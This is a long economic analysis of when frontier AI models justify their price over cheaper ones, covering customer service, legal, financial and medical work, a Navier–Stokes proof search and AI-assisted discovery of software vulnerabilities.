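A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba found larger differences between agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divides the agents into five groups and estimates the effect of using an AI assistant in each. One group replied about 12% faster with the assistant, while another replied about 9% slower. The share of the slower group's customers who came back within ten minutes also rose by 3.5 percentage points, so a company that gave every agent the assistant would be paying for a tool that makes some of them perform worse.

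Companies that tried to replace human agents have had mixed results. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. According to 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), the chatbot handled about two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and did the work of 700 full-time agents, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to profit that year.

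Those figures imply that the cases were easy, since each of the 700 agents would have had to finish a conversation every three minutes. The expected profit comes to about $1.45 per conversation, so a company paying $2.00 per resolution for a chatbot would lose money.

*What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025 so that customers could reach a person, after its chief executive admitted that it had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are. A Careerminds survey of 600 human resources staff, which 字母榜 also reports, found that 35.6% of the companies that had cut jobs because of AI had already refilled more than half of them. The survey covers all kinds of work, and Careerminds sells services to companies that are laying people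 off.

Most companies haven't cut support staff because of AI. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, in which 21% said their organisations had done so, by an average of 16.7%. Across everyone surveyed, that is an average cut of about 3.5%. Many support teams had more cases than they could handle before they bought a chatbot, so they have used it to answer more customers and hire fewer people. Those companies get faster service but no smaller wage bill, which makes it harder for a finance department to approve a more expensive model.

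### Whether cheap models are good enough

For ordinary questions, Fin's record supports Kharazian's argument. Fergal Reid, who runs Fin's AI research, told The Cognitive Revolution that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already intelligent enough for a large part of customer service. Fin's resolution rate rose by about 30 percentage points in the two years after launch, and better models accounted for only a few of those points. The rest came from improvements such as finding the right help article and giving the model better instructions.

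Apex improved results further, but through specialised training rather than greater general ability. One gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when Fin switched it from Sonnet to Apex. Fin reported this figure itself and presumably chose one of its better examples. Still, Fin earns money only from resolved cases, so it would have had little reason to move nearly all its English traffic to a worse model.

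Small models also save a lot of money if they are good enough. Fin's *Cost of Serving LLMs* (2025) estimated that running open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters on rented computers would cost 1% to 10% as much as using Claude Sonnet 3.7, while a 235-billion-parameter model would cost 40% more than Sonnet. Fin also required replies to begin within a quarter of a second. This rules out most models that reason at length before answering, though email allows more time.

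Vendors that charge per resolved case have more reason to choose cheap models. In the table, Astra's tokens cost 35 cents more per case than Sonnet 5.5's. Fin earns 99 cents for each extra resolution, so under the buyer's rule Astra would have to resolve 35 percentage points more cases to cover its extra cost. But a company that runs its own chatbot saves the full cost of having a person handle the case. It needs a gain of only 7 points if that cost is $5, and 1.3 points if it is $26. Companies that have expensive support staff and buy their tokens directly are therefore the most likely to pay for a frontier model in support. Competition between vendors narrows the difference, because a vendor with a better resolution rate also wins customers.

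Gartner predicts that costs will rise instead, with an AI resolution costing more than $3 by 2030. It expects vendors to stop selling below cost and to take on harder cases, which need more tokens and more skilled staff. Ordinary questions are unlikely to become that expensive, because $3 buys 1.5 million fresh input tokens at Sonnet 5.5's price, about 30 times as many as the whole case in the table. McCabe does expect to charge more, perhaps up to $4.99, for cases that save an employee an hour or more.

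### Disputes, refunds and regulated advice

Reid's example of a hard case was a refund under a vaguely written policy. The chatbot has to check several systems, use common sense and be right every time, "not 99 times out of 100". In 2025 Reid called this a frontier task, and Fin used Claude Sonnet for it.

Suppose a disputed payment takes a person an hour, at a cost of $30, and a chatbot needs ten times as many tokens as in the ordinary case. The tokens would cost $4.64 on Astra and $1.16 on Sonnet 5.5. If a wrong decision costs the company $100, an extra correct one is worth $130, so Astra's premium pays for itself if Astra is right 2.7 percentage points more often. The premium could therefore be well worth paying for disputed payments, even though it is far too high for questions about missing parcels.

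If an error costs $1,000 instead, Astra has to be right about 97.5% of the time to be worth using on a $30 case. At 99% accuracy, Astra would gain about $15 per case, while Sonnet at 97% would lose $2. If Astra were only 97% accurate, the company should give the case to a person.

Regulated companies have another reason to keep human agents. Reid said some of Fin's customers believe a regulator would understand a mistake by an employee but not one by a machine. A better model does little to ease that worry until regulators say what they will accept. Gartner expects new rules on AI to increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028.

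Specialised models are competing for the hard cases as well. By November 2026, Fin had its own model for requests with many steps and company rules, a task it had given to Anthropic in 2025. In Fin's tests, that model resolved 15% more cases than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model Fin tried, and made 37% fewer serious factual errors. Fin did not publish a comparison with Fable or Astra, so a premium for the very best models may remain.

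A frontier model could also justify its price by improving the chatbot. Fin sells a separate agent, Operator, that analyses past conversations and tests changes to the chatbot. If a company has 10,000 support conversations a month and each case handled by a human costs $5, raising the chatbot's resolution rate by one percentage point saves $500 a month before Fin's fees. One expensive analysis could achieve that while a cheap model keeps answering customers.

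## Legal, financial and medical work

An hour of a lawyer's or doctor's time usually costs more than an hour of an engineer's, but AI products for those professions bring in much less money than products for programmers. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies other than the model developers sell $3.7 billion of healthcare products a year and about $10 billion of coding products. The developers' own coding agents bring in another $24 billion. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had just passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue in September.

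General office work is a bigger market. Menlo attributes $25.0 billion to office chatbots. Independent companies receive $9.5 billion of that, which leaves about $15.5 billion for the model developers, or nearly two thirds of what they earn from coding agents. So demand outside coding isn't small, although some of these chatbot users are engineers. Companies often buy chatbots by the seat, and most seats go to people who ask a few questions a day. Heavy use of the most expensive models for a profession's main work has been slower to appear.

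### Legal research and drafting

Harvey doesn't publish its prices. The research firm Sacra reports a starting price of $1,200 per lawyer per month, with a 12-month commitment. Bind, a Harvey competitor, found that the earliest report gave a price of $1,200 a year, and that sites now quoting $1,200 to $2,000 a month cite other comparison sites. CostBench's *Harvey AI vs CoCounsel Pricing (2026)* uses a Harvey price of $300 a month in one example. It also lists plans for CoCounsel, a rival product from Thomson Reuters, at $220 to $500 a month.

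Even the highest of these prices is low compared with what lawyers charge. Spellbook's *Harvey AI Pricing* values a lawyer's hour at $700, the rate a client might pay. At that rate, a $1,200 monthly subscription costs less than two hours of work. A lawyer's hour costs the firm less than it charges clients, and if salary and overheads come to $200 an hour, the subscription has to save six hours a month to cover its cost.

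Randomised evidence suggests that AI could make legal work more productive. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024 on law students: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, which gives a model legal sources to work from. Each of 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The tasks included writing to a client and analysing a complaint. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Quality improved in four, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

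However, students are not experienced lawyers, and a later trial suggests that AI may help the most skilled people least. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial, which Schwarcz and three colleagues ran with about 100 students using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Students who used Gemini to summarise an unfamiliar legal rule wrote better memos in less time. They also did better on a follow-up memo that they wrote without AI. But when all the students had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini, many made it slightly worse, and the revisions tended to improve the weakest memos and harm the strongest.

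The benefit also depends on the form the help takes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a custom tool for reviewing default judgments in debt cases. Courts issue these judgments when someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The tool made reviewers faster and more accurate, which may be a first for a trial of AI in legal work. The paper also cites an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time needed to read a complaint by 30%, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

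None of these trials compared a frontier model with a cheaper one. The best evidence for that comparison is Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which tests legal agents on 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. In a typical task, an agent reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which ones a change of owner would affect. An agent gets credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion and contains no material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. The table shows four models at their highest effort settings.

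| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Astra costs $4.43 more per task than Sol and scores 3.9 percentage points higher, so under the buyer's rule it breaks even when a perfect result is worth about $114. That equals 34 minutes of a lawyer's time at $200 an hour, and reports on company sales take far longer to write. Fable is a poor choice for this work because it costs six times as much per task as Astra and scores half as well.

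The cost of checking is a much bigger obstacle than the premium. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, or $400, to check each report. If only a perfect report has value, Astra is worth using when a perfect one is worth more than about $2,700, or 13.5 hours of the lawyer's time. With Astra for Law, the threshold falls to about $1,960. These figures overstate the threshold for most real work, because a lawyer can correct a report that meets 94% of the criteria. But they show why a higher success rate can be worth much more than a lower token price. Halving Astra's price would lower its threshold by only $21.

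### Financial analysis

Checking may take less time in finance than in law, because an analyst can often look up a figure in a company's accounts. Suppose an analyst who costs $100 an hour needs to compare five companies using their annual reports, each 100,000 tokens long. An agent doing this loads all five reports, refers back to them over 40 steps and writes 30,000 tokens. With perfect caching, the job costs about $14.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra, $5.55 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 15 cents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at off-peak rates.

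If the analyst would have needed six hours and now spends two on checking, the agent saves $400 of work. Any of the three models would then be worth its price, provided the analysis is sound. Astra costs $8.65 more than Sonnet. If a typical mistake takes an hour to find and fix, Astra makes up the difference by preventing one mistake in every 12 comparisons. The risk of a wrong figure reaching an investment committee would strengthen the case for Astra.

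An analyst who ran ten such comparisons a month would use $142 of Astra tokens. If the employer instead paid $200 a month for a specialist product built on Astra, tokens would cost the seller 71% of that price, giving it a strong reason to switch to a cheaper model.

Savings on this scale should pay for the software within a month. But PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, an August 2026 survey that covers financial services, healthcare and media firms, finds that large companies expect AI to take five to six years to pay back, though they are still increasing their spending on it. Either the typical saving is much smaller than in this example, or most of the money goes on things other than tokens, such as connecting the software to old databases.

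### Notes from a doctor's conversation

An "ambient scribe" is software that transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Doctors spend so long on notes that this looks like an ideal use of AI, and several randomised trials have tested it.

The time savings have been modest. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, describes a trial at an academic medical centre in which scribes cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 9.5%. Some drafts contained clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools several studies and finds that the effect on documentation time could be anything from a large saving to a moderate increase.

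Doctors do seem to find their work easier with AI scribes. The same analysis describes a trial by Lukac and colleagues, who assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual routine. Both scribes significantly reduced the doctors' exhaustion and their task load, a measure of how demanding they find the work. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study had no control group, so the scribes may not explain the whole change. A hospital that struggles to keep its doctors might pay for a scribe even if it saved no time.

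Simulations have produced much larger time savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe reduced documentation time by 69.1% in mock appointments but did not significantly shorten the appointments. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that the time savings in earlier studies were clearest among doctors who used the scribe for most of their notes.

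Suppose a doctor who costs $150 an hour writes 400 notes a month, at five minutes each. Saving 9.5% of that time would free 3.2 hours, worth $475. That would cover a subscription of, say, $200 a month. For each note, the AI scribe might need 8,000 tokens of input, including the conversation and part of the patient's record, and 1,000 tokens of output. A note then costs 10 cents on Astra and about an eighth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna, not counting speech recognition.

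The United States has roughly a million doctors. If all of them used such a scribe, they would save time worth $5.7 billion a year. The table shows what the model's developer would receive at list prices.

| Model | Tokens per doctor per month | Tokens for a million doctors per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $42 | $500 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $125 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.52 | $6 million |

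Even if every doctor's scribe ran on Astra, the $500 million would be less than half a percent of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn a year. The average developer at the software company that He and colleagues studied used about 20 times as much in tokens as one of these doctors would on Astra.

The frontier premium is easy to justify here. Astra costs 10 cents more per note than Luna, and a five-minute correction costs $12.50, so Astra covers its extra cost if it prevents one such correction in about 120 notes. But even if the hospital paid frontier prices, the developer would earn little, because a ten-minute conversation contains few tokens. Longer tasks, such as reading a patient's whole history before each appointment, would use more.

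### Good scores and close competitors

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work that professionals would hand to a client or manager, such as a spreadsheet or presentation. The research group Epoch AI says it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in sectors that include finance, healthcare and government. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In an earlier round of results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

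Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has more recent scores. It uses OpenAI's tasks but rates models through blind comparisons of their work, using the Elo system from chess. If one model leads another by 120 points, judges should prefer its work about two thirds of the time.

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 |
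| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 1746 |

The top four models are within each other's margins of error, plus or minus 23 to 27 points. Anthropic's most expensive model so far has no measurable lead over its middle one, Sonnet, which costs a quarter as much for fresh input and output. Opus should beat DeepSeek's model in two out of three comparisons, but its output tokens cost 33 times as much at list price. The preference for Opus's version of a presentation isn't worth much money if the client would accept either one.

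OpenAI's models lead the legal test, but none is among the 15 highest-rated entries on GDPval-AA. A company that relies on a single test could easily choose the wrong model for its work.

A model can also score well and still not sell, because each test task comes with written instructions and the files it needs. In an office, someone has to find the files, ask the client what they want and take responsibility for the answer. A tool that writes the report in minutes may save only a small part of the time a case takes, just as faster coding has had limited effects on the amount of software that companies release.

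### What holds professional firms back

Law firms that charge by the hour can lose money by working faster. If a job takes ten hours at $700 an hour, the client pays $7,000. The smallest significant productivity gain in Schwarcz's trial was 50%. If all of that gain went into speed, the job would take 6.7 hours and the client would pay about $4,670. The firm gains only if it can sell the other 3.3 hours or charge more per hour. In-house legal departments and firms that charge fixed fees don't have this problem, so they should be the most willing to pay for a better model.

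Errors matter even when they are rare. In a 2025 evaluation cited by AI World (2026), Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, hallucinated 17% of the time. The best models have improved greatly since then, and Astra for Law makes about one material hallucination in every 33 tasks, but the lawyer doesn't know which task contains it. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $300 per task, so it's worth spending up to an hour and a half on a check that would reliably find the error.

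If the rate fell to one in 330, the expected loss would be $30 and it would be worth spending at most nine minutes on a check. A model that reliable could save a firm up to $270 per task, far more than any OpenAI model costs on this test. Reliability may therefore be the best argument for paying more for a frontier model in professional work. But Sol currently makes about as few material hallucinations as Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

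Liability makes it hard to avoid checking a model's work. Midwest Frontier AI lists American lawyers whom courts have fined or suspended over their use of AI, and a federal prosecutor who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using it to catch up on a filing. The model's developer doesn't share those penalties. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, by one of the researchers behind Schwarcz's trial, says that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers. Training may help. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* found that many lawyers knew little about where the models go wrong, and that practising on realistic documents made them less sceptical.

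Confidentiality limits which models a law firm can use. Gabe Pereyra, Harvey's co-founder, said in Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning* that a firm representing OpenAI couldn't send OpenAI's documents to Anthropic's models. Large firms therefore need access to several developers' models, which makes it easier to switch when one developer raises its prices.

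Large companies in China often want legal software to run on their own computers, according to 杨 (2026), in *Harvey估值155亿美元，法律AI的钱究竟好不好赚？*. That favours open-weight models. The article's example, the legal software company 幂律智能, gets more than 90% of its revenue from projects for large companies, which average 800,000 to 1 million yuan each (somewhat over $100,000). Its biggest cost is installing the software and connecting it to customers' systems. Law firms are slower to buy because the partners may not agree on a product that individual lawyers like.

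These obstacles matter more in some professions than in others. Clinical notes use so few tokens that the developer's revenue would stay low even if every hospital bought a scribe. In law, 杨 reports that more than 80% of the 100 largest American firms already use Harvey, so slow procurement can't be the main explanation. Hourly billing and the cost of checking are more convincing explanations, because they limit how much each lawyer uses a product after the firm has bought it.

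### Whether spending will follow

Pereyra thinks legal work has only just reached the stage coding was at in late 2025, when agents became good enough to change people's habits. Harvey's own figures give that view some support. Its recurring revenue rose from $100 million in August 2025 to $300 million by mid-2026 and more than $400 million in September. Its token use rose from about 1 trillion in January 2026 to a projected 13 trillion a month by the time of the interview.

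Some legal tasks are also expensive to run with agents. Pereyra says that a request to draft a document can cost $20 and that a review of 100,000 contracts can cost $20,000, or 20 cents per contract. If lawyers spent ten minutes on each contract at $200 an hour, the same review would cost $3.3 million. Few clients would have ordered it at that price, so this kind of spending on agents doesn't need to replace existing work.

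How much of Harvey's revenue reaches the model developers depends on the price of a token. At the time of the interview, Harvey was earning about $25 million a month. Menlo estimates that closed models cost an average of $0.70 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.13, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Harvey's 13 trillion tokens a month would cost $9.1 million at the closed-model price, or 36% of its revenue, and $1.7 million at the open-weight price, or 7%. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, since Harvey uses many of its tokens to index documents for searching, which is much cheaper than generating text.

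LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) argues that the AI developers "get the rent" from legal software. A share of up to 36% is a substantial rent for Harvey, but it would bring the developers about $109 million a year, or 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue.

Harvey's $400 million would correspond to about 28,000 lawyers if every customer paid $1,200 per lawyer per month, or about 111,000 at $300. The United States alone has more than a million lawyers, so there is plenty of room for growth. At those prices, Harvey's tokens at mid-2026 would have cost between $109 and $437 per lawyer per month, an eighth to a half of what He's developers used. A million lawyers with the same habits would spend $1.3 billion to $5.2 billion a year on tokens. Even the higher figure is 5% of the two companies' present revenue. For legal work to match coding,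 each lawyer would also have to use several times as many tokens.

Lawyers might spend as much on AI as developers do, since longer tasks use more tokens. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 took 64 turns and wrote 117,000 tokens on the average legal task, at a cost of about $18.90. A lawyer who gave it three such tasks every working day would spend more than $1,100 a month, more than the average developer at He's company spends.

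But the heaviest users also have the most to gain from a cheaper model. In the same test, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about 15% of the cost. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a specialised version of GLM-5.2 that extracts information from up to 10,000 documents at a time. This version gave better answers than the strongest models Harvey compared it with, at about a tenth of the cost. If a similar saving applied to the $20,000 contract review, the bill would fall to about $2,000, and none of it would have to go to an American developer.

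Tenet is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Harvey trained further for long legal tasks. Fireworks AI's *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work* says Tenet costs $5.92 per task, against $5.62 for the original, and completes nearly twice as many tasks. Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and is still working to bring the research into its product, so The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* goes too far in concluding that Harvey has "stopped renting" its models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Harvey has a clear reason to try to stop, since those suppliers are also potential competitors. OpenAI's Astra for Law already leads the test that Harvey helped to design.

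Pereyra also expects AI bills to become so large that customers will demand a detailed account of how their tokens were used. Pereyra cites law firms' bills, which divide time into six-minute units, as an example of a charge that clients can check. Customers who could see that much detail would presumably ask why an agent had used Astra for work that Sol could do.

Office work more broadly may follow the same path. THE Journal describes Menlo's figures as a sign that companies are moving from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents do. You and Bye name broad automation of white-collar work as one of the thresholds that could keep revenue growing at its recent pace. The balance of spending hasn't yet shifted toward office work. According to 岳, spending on office chatbots and assistants roughly tripled in the year to September 2026, while spending on coding products grew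 nearly eightfold.

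## Scientific research and the search for security flaws

Most models on sale can produce a passable contract summary or spreadsheet, but a weaker model may find nothing at all in scientific research or the search for software flaws, where a single success can be worth millions of dollars. The buyer's rule therefore favours the frontier model more strongly here than anywhere else. If the cheaper model never succeeds, a $10 million search with a one-in-ten chance of success makes sense whenever the result is worth more than about $100 million to the buyer.

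### What a famous proof cost

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked on the problem at the same time. They had the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first agents, and they wrote about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI also ran agents on the other open Millennium problems and a few more, which brought the total to 300 billion tokens.

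OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the Navier–Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The same number would cost $12 million on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither figure includes the cost of the large amount of text that agents reread. The table adds an estimate of that cost, assuming that input makes up 99% of the tokens, as it does for agents on OpenRouter, and that the agents read nearly all of it from the cache.

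| At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the output | $5.2 million | $12.0 million |
| Storing the output in the cache once | $1.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Rereading cached text | $5.1 million | $11.9 million |
| Total | $11.6 million | $26.9 million |

The estimate for rereading may be too high, because agents working on a proof probably reason for longer than agents that mostly open files. But the unreleased model may cost more to run than Astra. OpenAI also pays the cost of inference rather than the list price. With gross margins of 40–50%, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost the company $6 million to $7 million, which fits what the executives said.

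Another result from the same week was far cheaper. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. At the Navier–Stokes search's rate of about $13 per agent per hour, that would have cost about $66,000, which a university department could afford. But OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem would be cheap to solve, and it used more than half of its output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes.

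Checking the proof was cheap too. GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and verify it. Computer-checked proofs avoid the main obstacle in legal work, where paying a lawyer to check a report can cost far more than the tokens used to produce it.

### Who would pay for a proof

Each Millennium problem carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is about 9% of what the Navier–Stokes search would have cost a customer, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Willison thinks OpenAI wanted to show how powerful its latest model was. A company selling models may well gain millions from such publicity, but few of its customers would.

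OpenAI published the proof, so anyone can use it for free, and nobody can patent a theorem. The proof is what economists call a public good, because one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the producer can't easily charge for it. It could therefore be worth a great deal to the world even if no single buyer would pay $11.6 million for it.

Governments and charities fund mathematics for this reason, but their budgets are small by the standards of AI companies. The mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation had roughly $240 million a year in the early 2020s. At list prices, OpenAI's whole search would have cost $26.9 million in less than a week, about a tenth of the division's annual budget. At a revenue rate of $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in about six hours. Customers would have to order 39 such searches a year to add 1% to the combined revenue of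 OpenAI and Anthropic.

It's also unclear whether such work always needs the best model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems, Willison reports. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex heavily, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and settled a version of the Euler question in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI recognises that their work on it came first. If a year of two mathematicians' time costs $400,000, their approach cost much less than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's extra spending mostly bought speed, though the results are different and the Navier–Stokes problem may have been harder.

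Speed is worth most when researchers are competing to be first. OpenAI started its search on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it had a verified proof by September 6. Willison asks whether a rumour of an unpublished solution could now lead people to spend millions of dollars on models to solve the problem first. If so, demand from mathematicians would come in bursts. A seller would need enough chips to run 10,000 agents one week and other work for those chips the next.

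### Finding flaws in software

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either flaw could have let an attacker run code on someone else's server, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of a programme described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Another security firm, Wiz, independently found both.

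People had already searched the same code. In *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Tolmo, one of the auditors, describes a 2024 audit in which five people examined parts of PHP over 57 days. They found a crash related to one of the flaws discovered later but missed that flaw's most serious consequence. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the audit found 27 vulnerabilities. Budget constraints limited how much of the code the audit covered, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

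If all five auditors worked full time, they put in about 200 working days in total. At an assumed fee of $1,500 a day, that comes to $300,000, or about $11,000 per vulnerability. This average covers flaws of every severity, and a critical one is worth far more.

The same $300,000 would pay for nearly 59,000 runs of the 100-step agent described earlier, at $5.10 each on GPT-6.2 Astra. If only one run in 1,000 found a real flaw, the tokens would cost $5,100 per flaw, which is $5,900 less than the audit. The AI search would therefore be cheaper if an engineer paid $100 an hour could sort the real flaw from the false reports in less than 59 hours.

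A thousand runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would cost about $60. Even if it needed 80,000 runs to find the flaw, the tokens would cost less than on Astra. But 80,000 runs could produce a huge number of false reports that an engineer would have to read. So even when the cheaper model would eventually find the flaw, the frontier model can justify its price by raising fewer false alarms. The cheaper model's low price doesn't matter if it can't find the flaw in any number of runs.

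Many companies also offer bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A bounty hunter earns nothing from a failed search and often nothing for reporting a flaw that someone else has already reported. Suppose a bounty is $20,000 and a successful search costs $9,100, including 40 hours of checking. A hunter with no competitors makes $10,900. If three equally good teams find the flaw and only the first gets the money, each receives $6,667 on average, about $2,400 less than its costs. The PHP case suggests that duplicate discoveries could be common, since Tolmo counts three independent ones within six weeks. As good models spread, hunters may have to pay more for speed or stop searching.

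### Who pays for repairs

If 10 million website owners shared the cost of a $300,000 audit of PHP, each would pay three cents. But they all get the repaired software whether or not they pay, so most have no reason to contribute. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned the 2024 audit. In 2026, OpenAI organised the programme in which Calif found its flaw, so the model's seller was helping to provide the service, not just collecting revenue from it.

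The PHP Foundation, which supports the development of the PHP language, employs only its executive director and has 14 part-time contractors. Открытые системы's *PHP Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation is funded entirely by donations and grants. It used part of a grant to hire a developer briefly to handle an influx of reports, according to The PHP Foundation's *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026), and is now asking the companies that depend on PHP for more support. Such an organisation can hardly become a large buyer of frontier tokens, however valuable its software is.

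More discoveries might not help it much either. Developers saw signs of one of the two flaws in 2024, but the few who knew that part of the code well had other work and couldn't agree on a fix (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Software teams have a similar problem when AI writes code faster than people can review it. A team that can repair ten flaws a month has little use for a model that finds a hundred, unless the model also writes fixes the team can trust or identifies the ten worst flaws.

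Companies that search their own private software are better customers, because they keep the benefit. Suppose a retailer has a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $20 million, an expected loss of $400,000 a year. If regular searches with a frontier model cut the risk by 50% and searches with a cheaper model cut it by 40%, the retailer should pay up to $40,000 a year more for the frontier model. That would cover the price difference between Astra and DeepSeek's model for about 7,900 runs of the 100-step agent.

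If 25,000 companies each spent $40,000 a year on such searches, the total would be $1 billion, or about 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. Coding agents already bring in 24 times as much. Some of the security spending is probably also counted in the figures for engineering departments, so it may not all be new demand.

Attackers could keep the premium for the best model high, because a company that searches its software with the second-best model may leave flaws that an attacker with the best model can find. The company therefore has a reason to search again whenever a better model comes out. Repeating a search of unchanged code with the same model would probably find less, so spending could jump after each release and then fall back. Companies that change their code every day would have a steadier need for searches.

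### The hours scientists save

Everyday scientific work is another source of demand for AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving an average of just under seven hours a week, counting only the scientists who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026).

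The scientists estimated these savings themselves. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the study's researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists.

Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. At an assumed $50 an hour, saving seven hours a week is worth about $1,500 a month, or about $1,100 if a quarter of the saved time is spent checking.

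Either amount would pay for a lot of tokens, but many scientists don't need a lot. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, or about 275 each. If each message used 3,500 tokens, the average for a human request on OpenRouter, and a tenth of those were output, 275 messages would cost about $11 at Astra's list prices. Scientists who run agents for days would cost far more, but reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and a cheaper model may be good enough to summarise a paper.

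Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists mostly put the time they save back into research. That may be the best use of it, but it doesn't give a laboratory more money to spend on models, because a grant doesn't grow when the scientists it supports work faster. A company that saves an engineer's time can hope to sell more software.

### When the answer needs an experiment

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a smaller one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for governments and research funders is how to test the ideas that AI agents will produce.

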